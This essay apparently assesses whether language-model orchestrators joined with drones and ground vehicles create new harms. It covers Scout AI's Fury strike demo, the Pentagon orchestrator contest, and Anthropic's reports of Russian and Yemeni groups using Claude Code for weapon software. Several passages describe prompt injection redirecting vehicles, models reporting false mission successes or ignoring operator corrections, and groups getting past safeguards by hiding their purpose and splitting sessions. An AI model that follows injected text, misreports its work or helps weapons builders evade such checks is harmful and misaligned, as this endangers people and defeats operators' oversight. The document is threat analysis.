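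Every added service is also another way to mislead the orchestrator. The service may return false information or text with hidden instructions, which the model may follow. Rescorla's rule is that a model's behaviour can't be trusted once it takes input from a third party. A delivery note or web page could in theory redirect a van, even though the dispatcher's operator asked only for parcels to arrive on time.

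### Intruders

Security researchers have shown that they can access vehicles remotely. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep through its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it on a highway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024, Sam Curry and his colleagues found flaws in Kia's online systems through which they could locate, unlock and start millions of cars. Kia fixed the flaws.

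Miller and Valasek could affect how the car drove, but only after long study of a particular vehicle. Curry's group never gained control of steering or brakes, but the flaw they found was in a central service, so it affected a great many models at once. Access like theirs may be more useful to someone who wants to know where people go, and it needs no composite system because the cars already transmit their positions.

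Drones have had similar problems. In 2018 the security company Check Point described a flaw in DJI's login system that could have exposed customers' flight records and photographs and, for some business users, live video. DJI had already fixed it. Like the Kia flaw, it was in the company's online service, not the machines.

Connecting a language model adds another place to attack. Ramos Silva and Burke closed all of their server's public entry points and confirmed this with an outside check. They surveyed related work and found no other project connecting a model to drones or robots through MCP that had reported how exposed its own system was.

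They also cite a test of which tool calls MCP itself blocks. The developers of the Device Context Protocol, a rival standard for small electronic devices, collected 675 tool calls from five language models and checked which ones each standard would block. MCP's basic format check blocked none of the 138 attempts to go beyond the permitted abilities and only 1% of the attempts that came from hidden instructions. The rival standard blocked all of the first group and 78% of the second. The comparison may favor the rival standard because its developers also designed the test, and the devices were not aircraft. But the result is consistent with MCP's purpose, which is to describe tools and leave the server behind it to decide which commands are acceptable.

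#### AI agents as intruders

An intruder may also be an AI agent. Rescorla writes that models are very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that attackers currently have the advantage. Ramos Silva and Burke mention MAVAudit-Graph, in which several agents work together to test the security of drones that use MAVLink. It is meant to find flaws so that they can be fixed, but an attacker could use the same ability.

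An agent might also go beyond its instructions. Rescorla considers models unpredictable enough, even without an attacker, that operators should assume they will misbehave and limit the damage the models can do.

An agent that breaks into a computer is still far from commanding a vehicle. Most computers have no connection to one. Even inside a robotaxi company's office network, an agent would need access to the servers that send orders, authority to use them and some understanding of a private command system. The car's own driving software would still avoid hitting any people it recognised. Evidence that agents can break into ordinary computers therefore supports only the first part of a claim that they could take over vehicles. Getting from a computer to control of a drone would be easier because drones' command language is public.

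An intruder might not need to steer the cars to cause harm. In San Francisco, stationary autonomous cars delayed ambulances and firefighters. Driving software that blocks dangerous manoeuvres doesn't protect against a command to stop, which it has to accept for safety reasons.

### Lost links and closed accounts

The same connection gives other people ways to stop the system. An opponent can jam a radio link. Both sides in the war in Ukraine do this so often that some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead. A link can also fail on its own, as mobile networks did in San Francisco. The company that hosts the model can close the account, as AI companies have done over weapons work.

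Losing the link disrupts a mission most when the plan has to change. A drone that already holds its route can carry on, as one did through a four-minute disconnection in Ramos Silva and Burke's survey flight. But when drones are following a person, the plan changes with every sighting, so even a few minutes without the link could end the pursuit. Jamming is therefore a better defence against machines that need to keep coordinating than against a machine that already has its orders.

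A company can end the operation in every city at once by closing the user's account, but only if it recognises what is happening and the user has no substitute for its service. Ramos Silva and Burke's server makes substitution easy, which is convenient for research but makes any single company less able to stop a misuser.

### How much of the model can go on board

A user whose provider closes their account can still run an open-weight model, but the model has to be on board the vehicle or drone to keep working when the connection is lost. These are different properties, though people often confuse them. An open-weight model on a distant server still needs a connection, and a company could sell an on-board model that stops working when the licence ends.

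| Where the model runs | If the link fails | Who can withdraw it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's servers | The machines get no new plans | The provider | Depends on both the link and the account |
| A rented server with an open-weight model | The machines get no new plans | The company that rents out the server | The cost of powerful hardware |
| A laptop near the machines, with an open-weight model | A short radio link may still work | Nobody from a distance | Small models plan poorly |
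| The vehicle or drone itself, with an open-weight model | It can keep planning alone | Nobody from a distance | Weight, power and memory |

Memory sets the first limit on small hardware. The space that a model's parameters take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers can compress each parameter to about four bits with some loss of quality. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then takes up 0.75 gigabytes and one with eight billion takes up four gigabytes, so either would fit on a small robot's computer with eight gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from 2024 with 671 billion parameters, would need about 336 gigabytes, which is far too much for a small drone.

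Speed is the other limit. To produce each token, an ordinary language model has to read all its parameters from memory, so

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the model.

If the onboard computer reads 100 gigabytes a second, a four-gigabyte model can write at most 25 tokens a second, so a 40-token command would take at least 1.6 seconds. The model also has to process its instructions first, and DroneServer's tool list alone is 22,000 tokens long, so a designer would have to shorten it drastically. Running the model on board removes the network delay but can add an equally long one, and the drone still needs its autopilot for anything that requires a fast response.

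Researchers already run many models locally. Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed 22 earlier projects and counted 59 pairings of a project with a family of language models. In 23 of them, the model ran on the project's own hardware. Only nine of the 59 involved a real aircraft, and four of those ran the model locally. Only one project had flown more than one family of models on real aircraft, and it flew indoors with three models of fewer than 1.5 billion parameters each. "Locally" can also mean on a computer on the ground, so the models in those four pairings may not have been on board the aircraft.

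A machine that loses its connection does not always need a language model. In 2023 a racing drone with a small network trained by reinforcement learning beat expert human pilots using only onboard sensors and software. Such a network, trained for one task, could keep a drone on course without a connection, but it could not read a message, change the goal and assign new jobs to a van.

A larger vehicle, such as a van, could carry a powerful graphics card like the one that ran Alpamayo-R1 and direct nearby drones over a short radio link. It would not need a distant server or a provider's permission, though an opponent could still jam the local link. The van could command only the machines around it, so it would lose most of the reach that the cloud offers.

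The gap between hosted and open-weight models is also fairly small. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, lag by around six months to a year, and notes that the latest are competitive with the leaders on some tasks. But the most capable still need specialised hardware, so for now a system that works without a link to the cloud has to use a weaker orchestrator.

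## Demonstrations that join ground vehicles, drones and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from single drones or from fleets of one kind of vehicle. In February 2026 Scout AI, a Californian defence company, released a film in which language models directed an off-road vehicle and two drones that found an empty truck and destroyed it. This test joined all three technologies, so it is directly relevant to the premise that combining them creates new harm. The main question is whether the combined system did anything that the same people could not have done with the machines separately.

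### One order, three machines

Scout AI calls its software Fury. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, places the test at an undisclosed site in central California, and Scout AI (2026) described the mission in its own announcement. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

1. A commander gave Fury a goal in ordinary language.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters wrote a plan, and the commander approved it.
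3. The same model, acting as orchestrator, sent each machine its task in words. Smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, on the vehicle and the drones, turned those tasks into commands for the machines' own driving and flight software.
4. The vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones.
5. When one drone identified the truck, the orchestrator gave the other machines new tasks.
6. A drone carrying an explosive charge received clearance from the software and detonated on impact. Fury then assessed the damage.

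The whole mission took minutes. Fury's layers resemble those of the drone experiments, with a slow planner on top and fast control software underneath. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that Fury does not replace the code that keeps each machine stable, so it can work with vehicles from different manufacturers. It reads a machine's technical documentation and writes instructions in the format that machine already accepts, much like a tool call.

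The main difference from Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server is the extra layer of models on the machines. A drone with its own model can receive a task such as finding a red vehicle and work out the details itself, so it needs fewer messages from the planner. The model sizes are also plausible. By the earlier estimates for on-board hardware, a compressed model with 10 billion parameters fits on a small computer and needs about two seconds to write a short command, which is fast enough to choose a drone's next task but not to fly it. The planner would take up 50 gigabytes or more. Scout AI's announcement does not describe the computers it used or where the largest model ran, but the company claims that Fury can run near the machines and cope with poor communications.

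### How much the commander decided

Scout AI has given the example of an order to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation. The person giving such an order specifies the target and its rough location but leaves the rest to the models, including which machine goes where, in what order, and whether the truck in the camera image is the right one.

That last decision is easy to overlook because the test involved one truck in open country, where recognising the target is a small technical step. In a street with five blue trucks, the commander's instruction would not specify which one to attack, and that decision would determine who dies.

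Descriptions of the test differ on how autonomous it was. In February, Scout AI wrote that the commander approved the plan and that a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs reports that the system carried out the strike with no human intervention in real time. In April, when it announced new funding, Scout AI (2026) called the mission "fully autonomous". All three could be accurate if the commander approved the plan, watched, and never stepped in.

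But they use "in the loop" loosely. In debates about autonomous weapons, including international talks, a human in the loop normally has to consent before the machine strikes, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. By that usage, Scout AI's commander was in the loop for the plan and at most on the loop for the strike. Neither the company's announcement nor Jacobs's account mentions separate consent just before the explosion.

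Fury may also carry out a plan that the commander didn't approve, because it changes the plan during the mission. Scout AI presents this as an advantage, which it is when the target moves. The company writes that Fury enforces limits on timing, mission phases and authority, which could keep the changes within what the commander intended, but it doesn't report any tests of those limits.

### One success on film

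Scout AI ran the test and published the film itself. It says the film shows real hardware, with no computer-generated images, scripted control or manual operation. It does not give the number of attempts or failures, or say whether anyone tried to jam the radio links or deceive the cameras.

These omissions matter a good deal. By the formula used earlier for the drone trials, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of only 21%:

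1 ÷ (1 + 3.84) ≈ 0.21.

Even this assumes that there was just one attempt. If the company filmed ten missions and released the best, the film is compatible with a success rate of 10% or less. Nobody outside the company can tell how many attempts there were. Fury also assesses the damage itself at the end of its mission. If it reports false successes, as models did in the drone trials, a commander could wrongly believe that a target has been destroyed.

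The test also had no opponent, because the target was an unarmed truck that the company had provided. According to New Atlas, the Soviet army in the Second World War trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks but used Soviet tanks for the training, and the dogs' first use in combat ended disastrously. A model that has learned to recognise vehicles in one setting can fail in another for a similar reason, and nothing in the film rules out such a failure here.

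Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, and his colleagues estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment, which would put deployment in early 2027 at the earliest.

According to Jacobs, Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, thinks it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and securely when related civilian models sometimes fail at tasks as simple as online shopping. He does not oppose the effort, and thinks the United States needs AI in defence to remain competitive.

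Scout AI could answer that failures at shopping predict little about its models, because it retrains them for planning missions and interpreting images. That is a fair reply about reliability, since a model trained for a narrow job is often better at it, but it doesn't address security. An opponent in war will look for inputs that mislead the model, and success in ordinary testing is weak evidence of how the model will handle inputs that nobody has tried yet. Collin Otis, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that the software follows defined rules of engagement, but Scout AI would need to show that it still does so when someone deliberately tries to deceive it.

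### Scout AI since the test

In April 2026 the company raised $100 million. It reported a staff of 34 and, in its first year, $11 million in contracts with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. It had also introduced Ox, an orchestrator for command systems.

A report relayed by OODA Loop describes four-seater all-terrain vehicles driving hillside trails at a military base in California to train a model called Fury. Its developer plans to use the model for logistics first and for autonomous weapons soon afterwards. This order is sensible because a vehicle that takes supplies to the wrong place can usually be redirected. It would also produce many hours of driving data before the model was used to select targets.

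None of this is a second strike test with published results. In its April announcement, Scout AI still cited the earlier mission as its public demonstration. Investors may have seen more than the public has, but their investment is only indirect evidence that the system works.

### The Pentagon's contest for an orchestrator

A contest run by outsiders could supply some of what the film lacks. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's technology office announced a $100 million prize challenge for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that would translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by machines. The software has to work with many kinds of vehicle. The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous systems, are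 partners.

The contest consists of increasingly difficult rounds, or sprints. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, companies that fail a round drop out, while the best go straight to contracts for large-scale use. The evaluators test each entry live, focusing on whether it reduces the operator's workload and whether it can integrate different unmanned systems.

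Those criteria reflect what the military expects from language. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest opened, wanted commanders to direct machines "through plain language" instead of menus and programming, stating the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. Neither criterion measures how accurately a drone finds or hits a target.

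#### Who takes part, and on what terms

AI companies set different limits on their involvement in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. SpaceX and xAI entered together, and xAI works on the whole project, according to The Decoder. OpenAI limited its part to turning spoken commands into digital instructions. OECD's *OpenAI Provides Voice Command AI for Pentagon Drone Swarm Competition* (2026) notes that this role excludes operating the drones or controlling weapons.

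Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest on 11 February, although its submission had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records of an internal ethics review that preceded the decision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The proposal can be consistent with the company's demand for guarantees against autonomous weapons without human oversight, because a voice interface can leave that oversight in place.

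Some defence officials were uneasy about letting generative AI (models that produce text and similar output) control drones rather than only translate orders. OpenAI's limit is based on the same distinction. The limit is meaningful when the order is specific. For example, "Drone three, return to base" has one correct translation, and a wrong one is easy to spot.

Orders like those Donovan described are harder. Suppose a commander tells a swarm to watch a ridge and stop anyone from crossing. A person or program must decide whether "stop" means to warn, block or shoot, how many drones to send, and what counts as crossing. If the language model fills in those details, it is planning, even if the contract describes its role differently. If another program fills them in, the model must still choose which of that program's commands best matches the commander's words. So a model used as a translator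 can change the outcome of a mission without controlling a drone. A useful limit would have to specify which decisions the model may not make.

#### The outcome by November

TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* described the contest as lasting six months, so it would have ended in July. On 19 November the department announced that the program had "advanced" but named no winner. The department will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

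The delay could mean that the task is hard, that the organisers added rounds, or that procurement is slow, so it is only weak evidence of how hard the task is. But after ten months and the offer of $100 million, no public result yet shows that one operator can reliably direct a mixed fleet by voice. TechRadar also noted that true military swarming remained largely unproven in combat.

### Two cases without a language model in charge

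A better way to find out what the language model contributes is to look at systems that do part of what Scout AI's system does without a large model to interpret orders. This applies the earlier removal test across different projects, because nobody has run it on a single project.

In January 2026, in a Swedish test called ALMA, a drone used a small onboard model to choose a target and strike it. The American defence company Shield AI flew different types of aircraft together using Hivemind, its autonomous piloting software. Hivemind is not a language model that turns a commander's sentences into plans.

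The ALMA test covers the final and most lethal part of the Scout AI mission, in which a drone has to recognise something and fly into it. A small model can do both. The test did not involve a ground vehicle, however. Shield AI's flight covers coordination between different kinds of machine, but they were all aircraft, which have more in common with each other than with a truck.

The comparison is flawed because the projects also used different machines, engineers and sites. A proper experiment would keep Scout AI's vehicle, drones and commander and change only how the commander gives orders: first through menus, then through a model that only translates, then through a model that also plans. It would measure the commander's time and count wrong targets as well as destroyed trucks. The two cases alone can show what is possible without a language model, but not how much better or worse a given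 system is with one.

### Lethality

A language model seems to add very little to a single strike. Without the large planner in Scout AI's demonstration, a person could have sent the vehicle and drones to the same places, and a drone like the one in the ALMA test could have done the rest. Because the target truck was parked at a known location, even a fixed plan prepared in advance might have been enough.

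Michael Dodd, a senior Pentagon technology official, seems to disagree, saying that the orchestrator would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of autonomous systems (Jamison, 2026, *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*). The two views are compatible if he meant the lethality of a whole fleet rather than of each drone, because a fleet does more damage if one person can use more of it.

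### Ease of command

How many machines one person can direct depends on how often each needs attention and for how long:

machines per operator = time between interventions ÷ time per intervention.

Suppose each drone needs a new order every five minutes, and the operator spends 20 seconds entering it through menus and 10 seconds checking the camera picture. If speech cuts the entry time to five seconds, the numbers change as follows.

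| How the operator works | Time per drone | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Menus, with a check of the picture | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Speech, with a check of the picture | 15 seconds | 20 |
| Speech, with no check | 5 seconds | 60 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Once giving orders becomes quick, checking takes up most of the operator's time, and the largest remaining gain comes from skipping it. Plain language makes a fleet easier to command, but it also increases the pressure to remove the human judgement that is supposed to keep the fleet safe. An army that insists on the check gets some of the benefit, but far from all of it.

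A model that both translates and plans can give most of the orders itself, so the operator states one goal and approves one plan, as Scout AI's commander did. The number of machines an operator can control this way depends on how well the model keeps track of them.

### Coordination across unlike machines

Shield AI's flight suggests that software can coordinate different kinds of machines without processing language. Armies can also coordinate them using people and existing equipment. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration in November that combined coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. Much of Scout AI's mission was a fixed sequence of driving to a point, releasing the drones, searching and striking, which a conventional program could run.

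A language model may make the combination faster to prepare. Engineers ordinarily write and test an interface for each new machine. If Fury can read a machine's documentation and produce the right commands, a unit could add a vehicle that nobody had planned for, perhaps in the field. Anthropic's robot dog experiment gives this claim some independent support, since its model connected to an unfamiliar robot within minutes. However, Scout AI has not said how many types of machine it has tried or how often the first attempt works, and a wrong command to an armed drone is more dangerous than one to a robot dog.

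A language model might also add flexibility once the mission has begun. New Atlas contrasts Fury with older systems that follow elaborate flowcharts, in which engineers have to foresee each alternative. A language model can respond to events the engineers did not foresee. In the film, the model gave the machines new tasks after one drone saw the truck, but a flowchart could easily include that event. A surprise, such as a blocked track or a second truck, would have been a better test.

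Flexibility also introduces new kinds of failure. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) point out that a drone flying between set points "cannot misinterpret an instruction", whereas a system built on language models can. Such a system can also take in a correction without acting on it, or resist an operator's assessment, in ways that military planners cannot detect. If a person types the wrong coordinates, someone can check them, but if a model misunderstands what the commander wanted, the plan may look reasonable even though it is wrong.

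### Whether the harm is new

On this evidence, language models help most with ease of command, somewhat with coordination, and almost not at all with the lethality of a single strike. Scout AI's film is therefore better evidence that the three abilities can be combined than that combining them creates new harm. It shows them working together at least once, but a few people with the same machines could have destroyed that truck without a language model.

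The case for new harm is stronger for one person carrying on many strikes against changing targets for hours, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. That takes a large crew without an orchestrator. An orchestrator would stop crew size from limiting the number of attacks, which is the change that Brundage and colleagues worried about in 2018, and the removal test would then count it as a necessary part. But this is also the task that depends most on the skills in which models were weakest in the drone trials, keeping track of long missions and reporting honestly on them.

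A large crew also limits attacks because its members can question or refuse an order. Language models could in principle do the same. Defense One reports a study in which agents based on the best-known models rejected about 98% of military commanders' orders. An army would find such a model useless, and companies like Scout AI retrain theirs for military work. If the retraining works, a commander could order a strike that no soldier or machine would refuse. Smaller crews would make that possible even if the drones became no deadlier or more accurate.

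## Whether small groups can build such a system

Scout AI had professional engineers, defence contracts and a site where it could blow up a truck. The premise of wider access is that AI now lets small groups with none of these build composite systems they could not have built before.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other means available:

uplift = what a group achieves with AI − what the same group would achieve with its best alternative.

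A comparison of what a group can build with and without a language model has to cover the same time and money in both cases. Without the model, a group can still buy a drone that flies itself to a point, download an open-source autopilot and hire a programmer, so it rarely starts from nothing. If a language model writes in a day what a freelancer would have written in a week, the uplift is the six days and the freelancer's fee saved, not the whole program.

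How much a language model helps also depends on who uses it. It mostly saves time for a trained engineer, but it may make the project possible for someone who can't program and can't openly advertise for help with an attack.

Project Fetch, Anthropic's robot dog experiment, measured uplift properly, though on a tiny scale, by having similar people attempt the same task with and without Claude. But the participants had a working robot and no reason to hide what they were doing, so the experiment tested little beyond the software work.

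How much that matters depends on how much of a project is software. If software takes up a fraction f of the total time, and AI makes it s times faster, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f ÷ s.

Suppose that AI makes programming ten times faster.

| Share of the project that is software | Time the project takes with AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% of what it took before |
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 28% |

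The tenfold figure is invented, and the formula assumes that the stages happen one after another. The formula also does not apply to a group that could never have written the software without AI, because AI determines whether that group's project happens at all. For other groups, disagreements about wider access are largely about the value of f.

### A drone swarm by freelance programmers

In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report on misuse of its Claude models. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to develop software for the weapons themselves.

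One of the Russian cases comes closest to a composite system. A small team set out to build a swarm of attack drones that would need no pilots. They used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and test programs directly in a user's files. The work began in mid-May 2026, so everything Anthropic describes took less than four months.

In the design, a small language model on board the drones would choose between attacking, observing and returning, and other software would coordinate the swarm. According to Anthropic, the onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved.

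Claude did a programmer's job, and the team's own software would have handled the orchestration, with Claude taking no part in any flight. The wider-access premise is therefore separate from the earlier question of how well a large model commands a drone, because a model that loses track of a ten-minute survey can still write a program that keeps track of it. For the same reason, closing the team's accounts stopped Claude's help but left the team with the code it had already saved.

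The team ran its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. It is unclear whether the team ever tested the system in the field, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* (2026).

Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found that eight did only ordinary freelance work. It infers that the group was a small, specialised team with ties to a regional university rather than a Russian state body. The team claimed to have funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian state programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim is true, the case is weaker evidence of what a group can do on its own.

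### A rocket cell in Yemen

The case in northern Yemen involved larger weapons. Anthropic found a cell with three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of related missiles. The cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

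Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through because the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The members eventually fired a guided rocket, and within hours they asked Claude to help them work out what had gone wrong.

This case is relevant to the premise because a small group would otherwise need scarce specialists to write guidance software, although it involves a rocket rather than a composite system of vehicles and drones. The result is hard to interpret because Claude's work was good enough for the cell to risk a launch, but the launch apparently failed, and the fault could have been in the software, the rocket or the preparations on the day.

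| | Russian team | Yemeni cell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A swarm of autonomous attack drones | A guided rocket and two missile programmes |
| Furthest known stage | Simulation and real circuit boards | A test launch |
| What Anthropic saw | The team writing code and loading software onto boards | The cell writing code, then asking why its test had failed |
| What Anthropic infers | A small freelance team, not a state body | No working weapon in service, as far as the evidence goes |
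| Still unknown | Whether the system flew, and who paid for it | The cause of the failure, and the state of the wider programme |

### Experts who work faster

Anthropic writes that in all four cases of weapons development, the people involved already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. They lacked programming labour, or preferred not to pay for it. The cases therefore support only the narrower claim that a few specialists can now do software work that used to take a larger team. None of them shows a model turning amateurs into weapons engineers.

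Anthropic's accounts of the Russian drone team and the Yemeni cell also give no figure for uplift. Each has a part headed "Weapons development uplift", but the diagrams in it show the stages of development that the work covered. They do not compare either group with a similar one that used open-source software and human programmers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the help was useful. The Russian team disguised its location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the Yemeni cell persisted through repeated refusals. People seldom go to that much trouble for a tool that is no better than a free alternative. However, they may have valued it for being cheap and quick, which would be modest uplift.

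The sample is also skewed in both directions. Anthropic can find only Claude users whom it detects, so a careful group running an open-weight model on its own computer would never appear. Groups that tried Claude, got nowhere and gave up would be just as hard to find, and leaving them out makes the model look more useful than it is. The company also has a commercial interest in presenting its models as capable and its monitoring as necessary. However, it voluntarily disclosed that its safeguards had let part of the work through, which reflects badly on it.

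The threat report's strongest case of one person doing the work of a team involves a surveillance platform, not a weapon. A single subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering on the platform, which covers about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the user but could not shut the platform down.

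The case for new harm also looked strongest for following people, because it needs no explosive. But this consultant worked for a state, which presumably supplied the access to the phone networks. A private group with the same software but no such access would have no data to run it on.

### Tests of targeting and weapons engineering

Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) alongside the threat report. In it, the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, tested how well models find people from scraps of information and write control software for simulated weapons.

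Stronger models perform much better in both areas. In one of the simulated weapons tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 20% of 540 attempts and the much weaker Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.7%. Newer models were not always better, as Mythos Preview did slightly better on this task than the later Mythos 5. The best models did well in the easiest conditions, but no model did so consistently in the hardest.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored only 1.6% on that task, but it beat Sonnet 5 on another. Anthropic ranks the open-weight models it tested behind the leading models, but it expects the gap to close and warns against relying on it for protection. The performance of open-weight models matters more for wider access than the top scores do, because nobody can withdraw a model that a group has already downloaded.

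Speed may be the most relevant result for finding people. One test gave models collections of simulated social media posts, typically about 37,000 words long. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read one collection, while Mythos Preview delivered its complete assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic argues that, because the information is often freely available, the high cost of the labour to search it protects people from this kind of attention more than secrecy does.

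The same tests show that this ability falls well short of what directing a drone would require. When models tried to work out where real people lived from a week of their posts, at least one model reliably got within a kilometre of home for only 8% of them, and Anthropic thinks some of those were lucky guesses. Knowing where someone lives also doesn't establish where they are now. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test finding someone in near real time in a thinly populated area.

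Other limits make the results hard to translate into uplift, which Anthropic says it did not measure directly. All the weapons tasks took place in simulation, and they compared models with one another rather than with human engineers, so a model that beats its predecessor may still do worse than a freelance programmer. But the models worked without the internet, ready-made solutions or a human partner, all of which a real group would have, so the researchers consider the scores a lower bound.

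Asked about the past year, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Reuters that if someone had wanted to improve a drone or a missile's software then, "the models just wouldn't be as good at that task as they are now" (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The tests can't confirm this, because they only include models from 2026. His claim is plausible given how quickly other programming scores have risen, but he was comparing models, not what groups achieve with them.

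### Armed groups that already fly drones

AI's contribution has to be measured against what armed groups can already do with drones, which is considerable and growing. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), counts 469 armed groups outside state control that used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. ACLED monitors political violence worldwide, and its count includes rebels, militias, gangs and cartels.

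Some of the fastest growth has been in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where the most active group is JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate. In its first drone attack, in September 2023, JNIM dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) cites ACLED figures of fewer than ten armed strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 187 from 2023 to mid-November 2026. If the two counts use the same definition, roughly 100 of those strikes happened in 2026.

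Colombia's drone attack numbers are higher. The defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to the Guardian. ACLED counted fewer than half as many in 2025 but also recorded a steep rise. *Colombia es el país con más ataques con drones en América Latina* (Díaz, 2026) describes an intelligence report with a count of 418 so far in 2026. Díaz calls this a 125% increase, but 418 is only about 26% more than 333.

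| Drone attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JNIM in West Africa | The first | Fewer than 10 | About 80 | Roughly 100 by mid-November |
| Colombia | 0 | 61 | 333 | 418 by October |

Human teachers and cheap equipment account for much of small groups' ability to use drones. A spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained its members in a 30-day course in 2023. About ten months later, the group first used attack drones in battle. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that the country supports illegal armed groups in the region. The same article cites UN experts who reported that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches.

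Armed groups in Myanmar learned more from one another. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones there to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, networks that share it, and improvised production.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause. JNIM's armed strikes rose at least eightfold between 2024 and 2025. If Klein is right, models were still much worse at drone software in the autumn of 2025, and most of that rise had probably happened by then.

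Rida Lyammouri, an analyst who studies the Sahel, said in early 2026 that offline AI tools were speeding up the shift to drones, as Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* reports. He said groups used these tools, including an open model from the French company Mistral, to produce training material. This may well be true of the training material, which any language model can write. But it is a single analyst's claim, and nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks would not have happened without the tools.

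These groups have not built the kind of system at issue here. La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026) summarises an August report in which UN monitors still describe JNIM's attacks as rudimentary. The monitors found no swarm attacks by JNIM or by Islamic State's two branches in the region.

The FLA launched about 25 drones at an airport in March 2026, but Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, point out that this was a swarm only in the loosest sense. Stricter definitions, including NATO's, require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate with one another in flight. A large coordinated launch can instead rely on people to control the drones and communicate with one another.

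### Scarce engineers or scarce materials

People who think language models could help small groups build such systems point to the shortage of engineers. Getting different machines to work together takes someone who understands flight control, communications and cameras, and can find out why they fail in combination. Such people are rare and well paid, and most want nothing to do with an attack. Each recruit might also reveal the plan. If a model does their work, a group can be smaller and attract less attention.

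The Yemeni cell's use of Claude fits this account, as do the range of software that the Russian team produced in a few months and the second phase of Project Fetch, in which a model connected to an unfamiliar robot within minutes. Anthropic expects the effect to give small groups expertise they never had and to let states get past a shortage of analysts and engineers.

Sceptics reply that a lack of software never stopped most groups. Lyammouri and Milnes modelled the threat using 245 drone incidents, and judge that limited stocks of equipment, rather than limited ability, probably keep groups in the Sahel from more damaging attacks. To gain new skills, groups also need training, enough drones to lose some in practice, and support from specialists, including people who can handle explosives. JNIM carries out the most strikes in the region, yet it had shown no new capability for over a year.

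A group with more willing pilots than drones gains little from an orchestrator that lets one person fly many drones, the change that worried Brundage and colleagues. Pilots are also improving without AI. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the share of operators at a basic level fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

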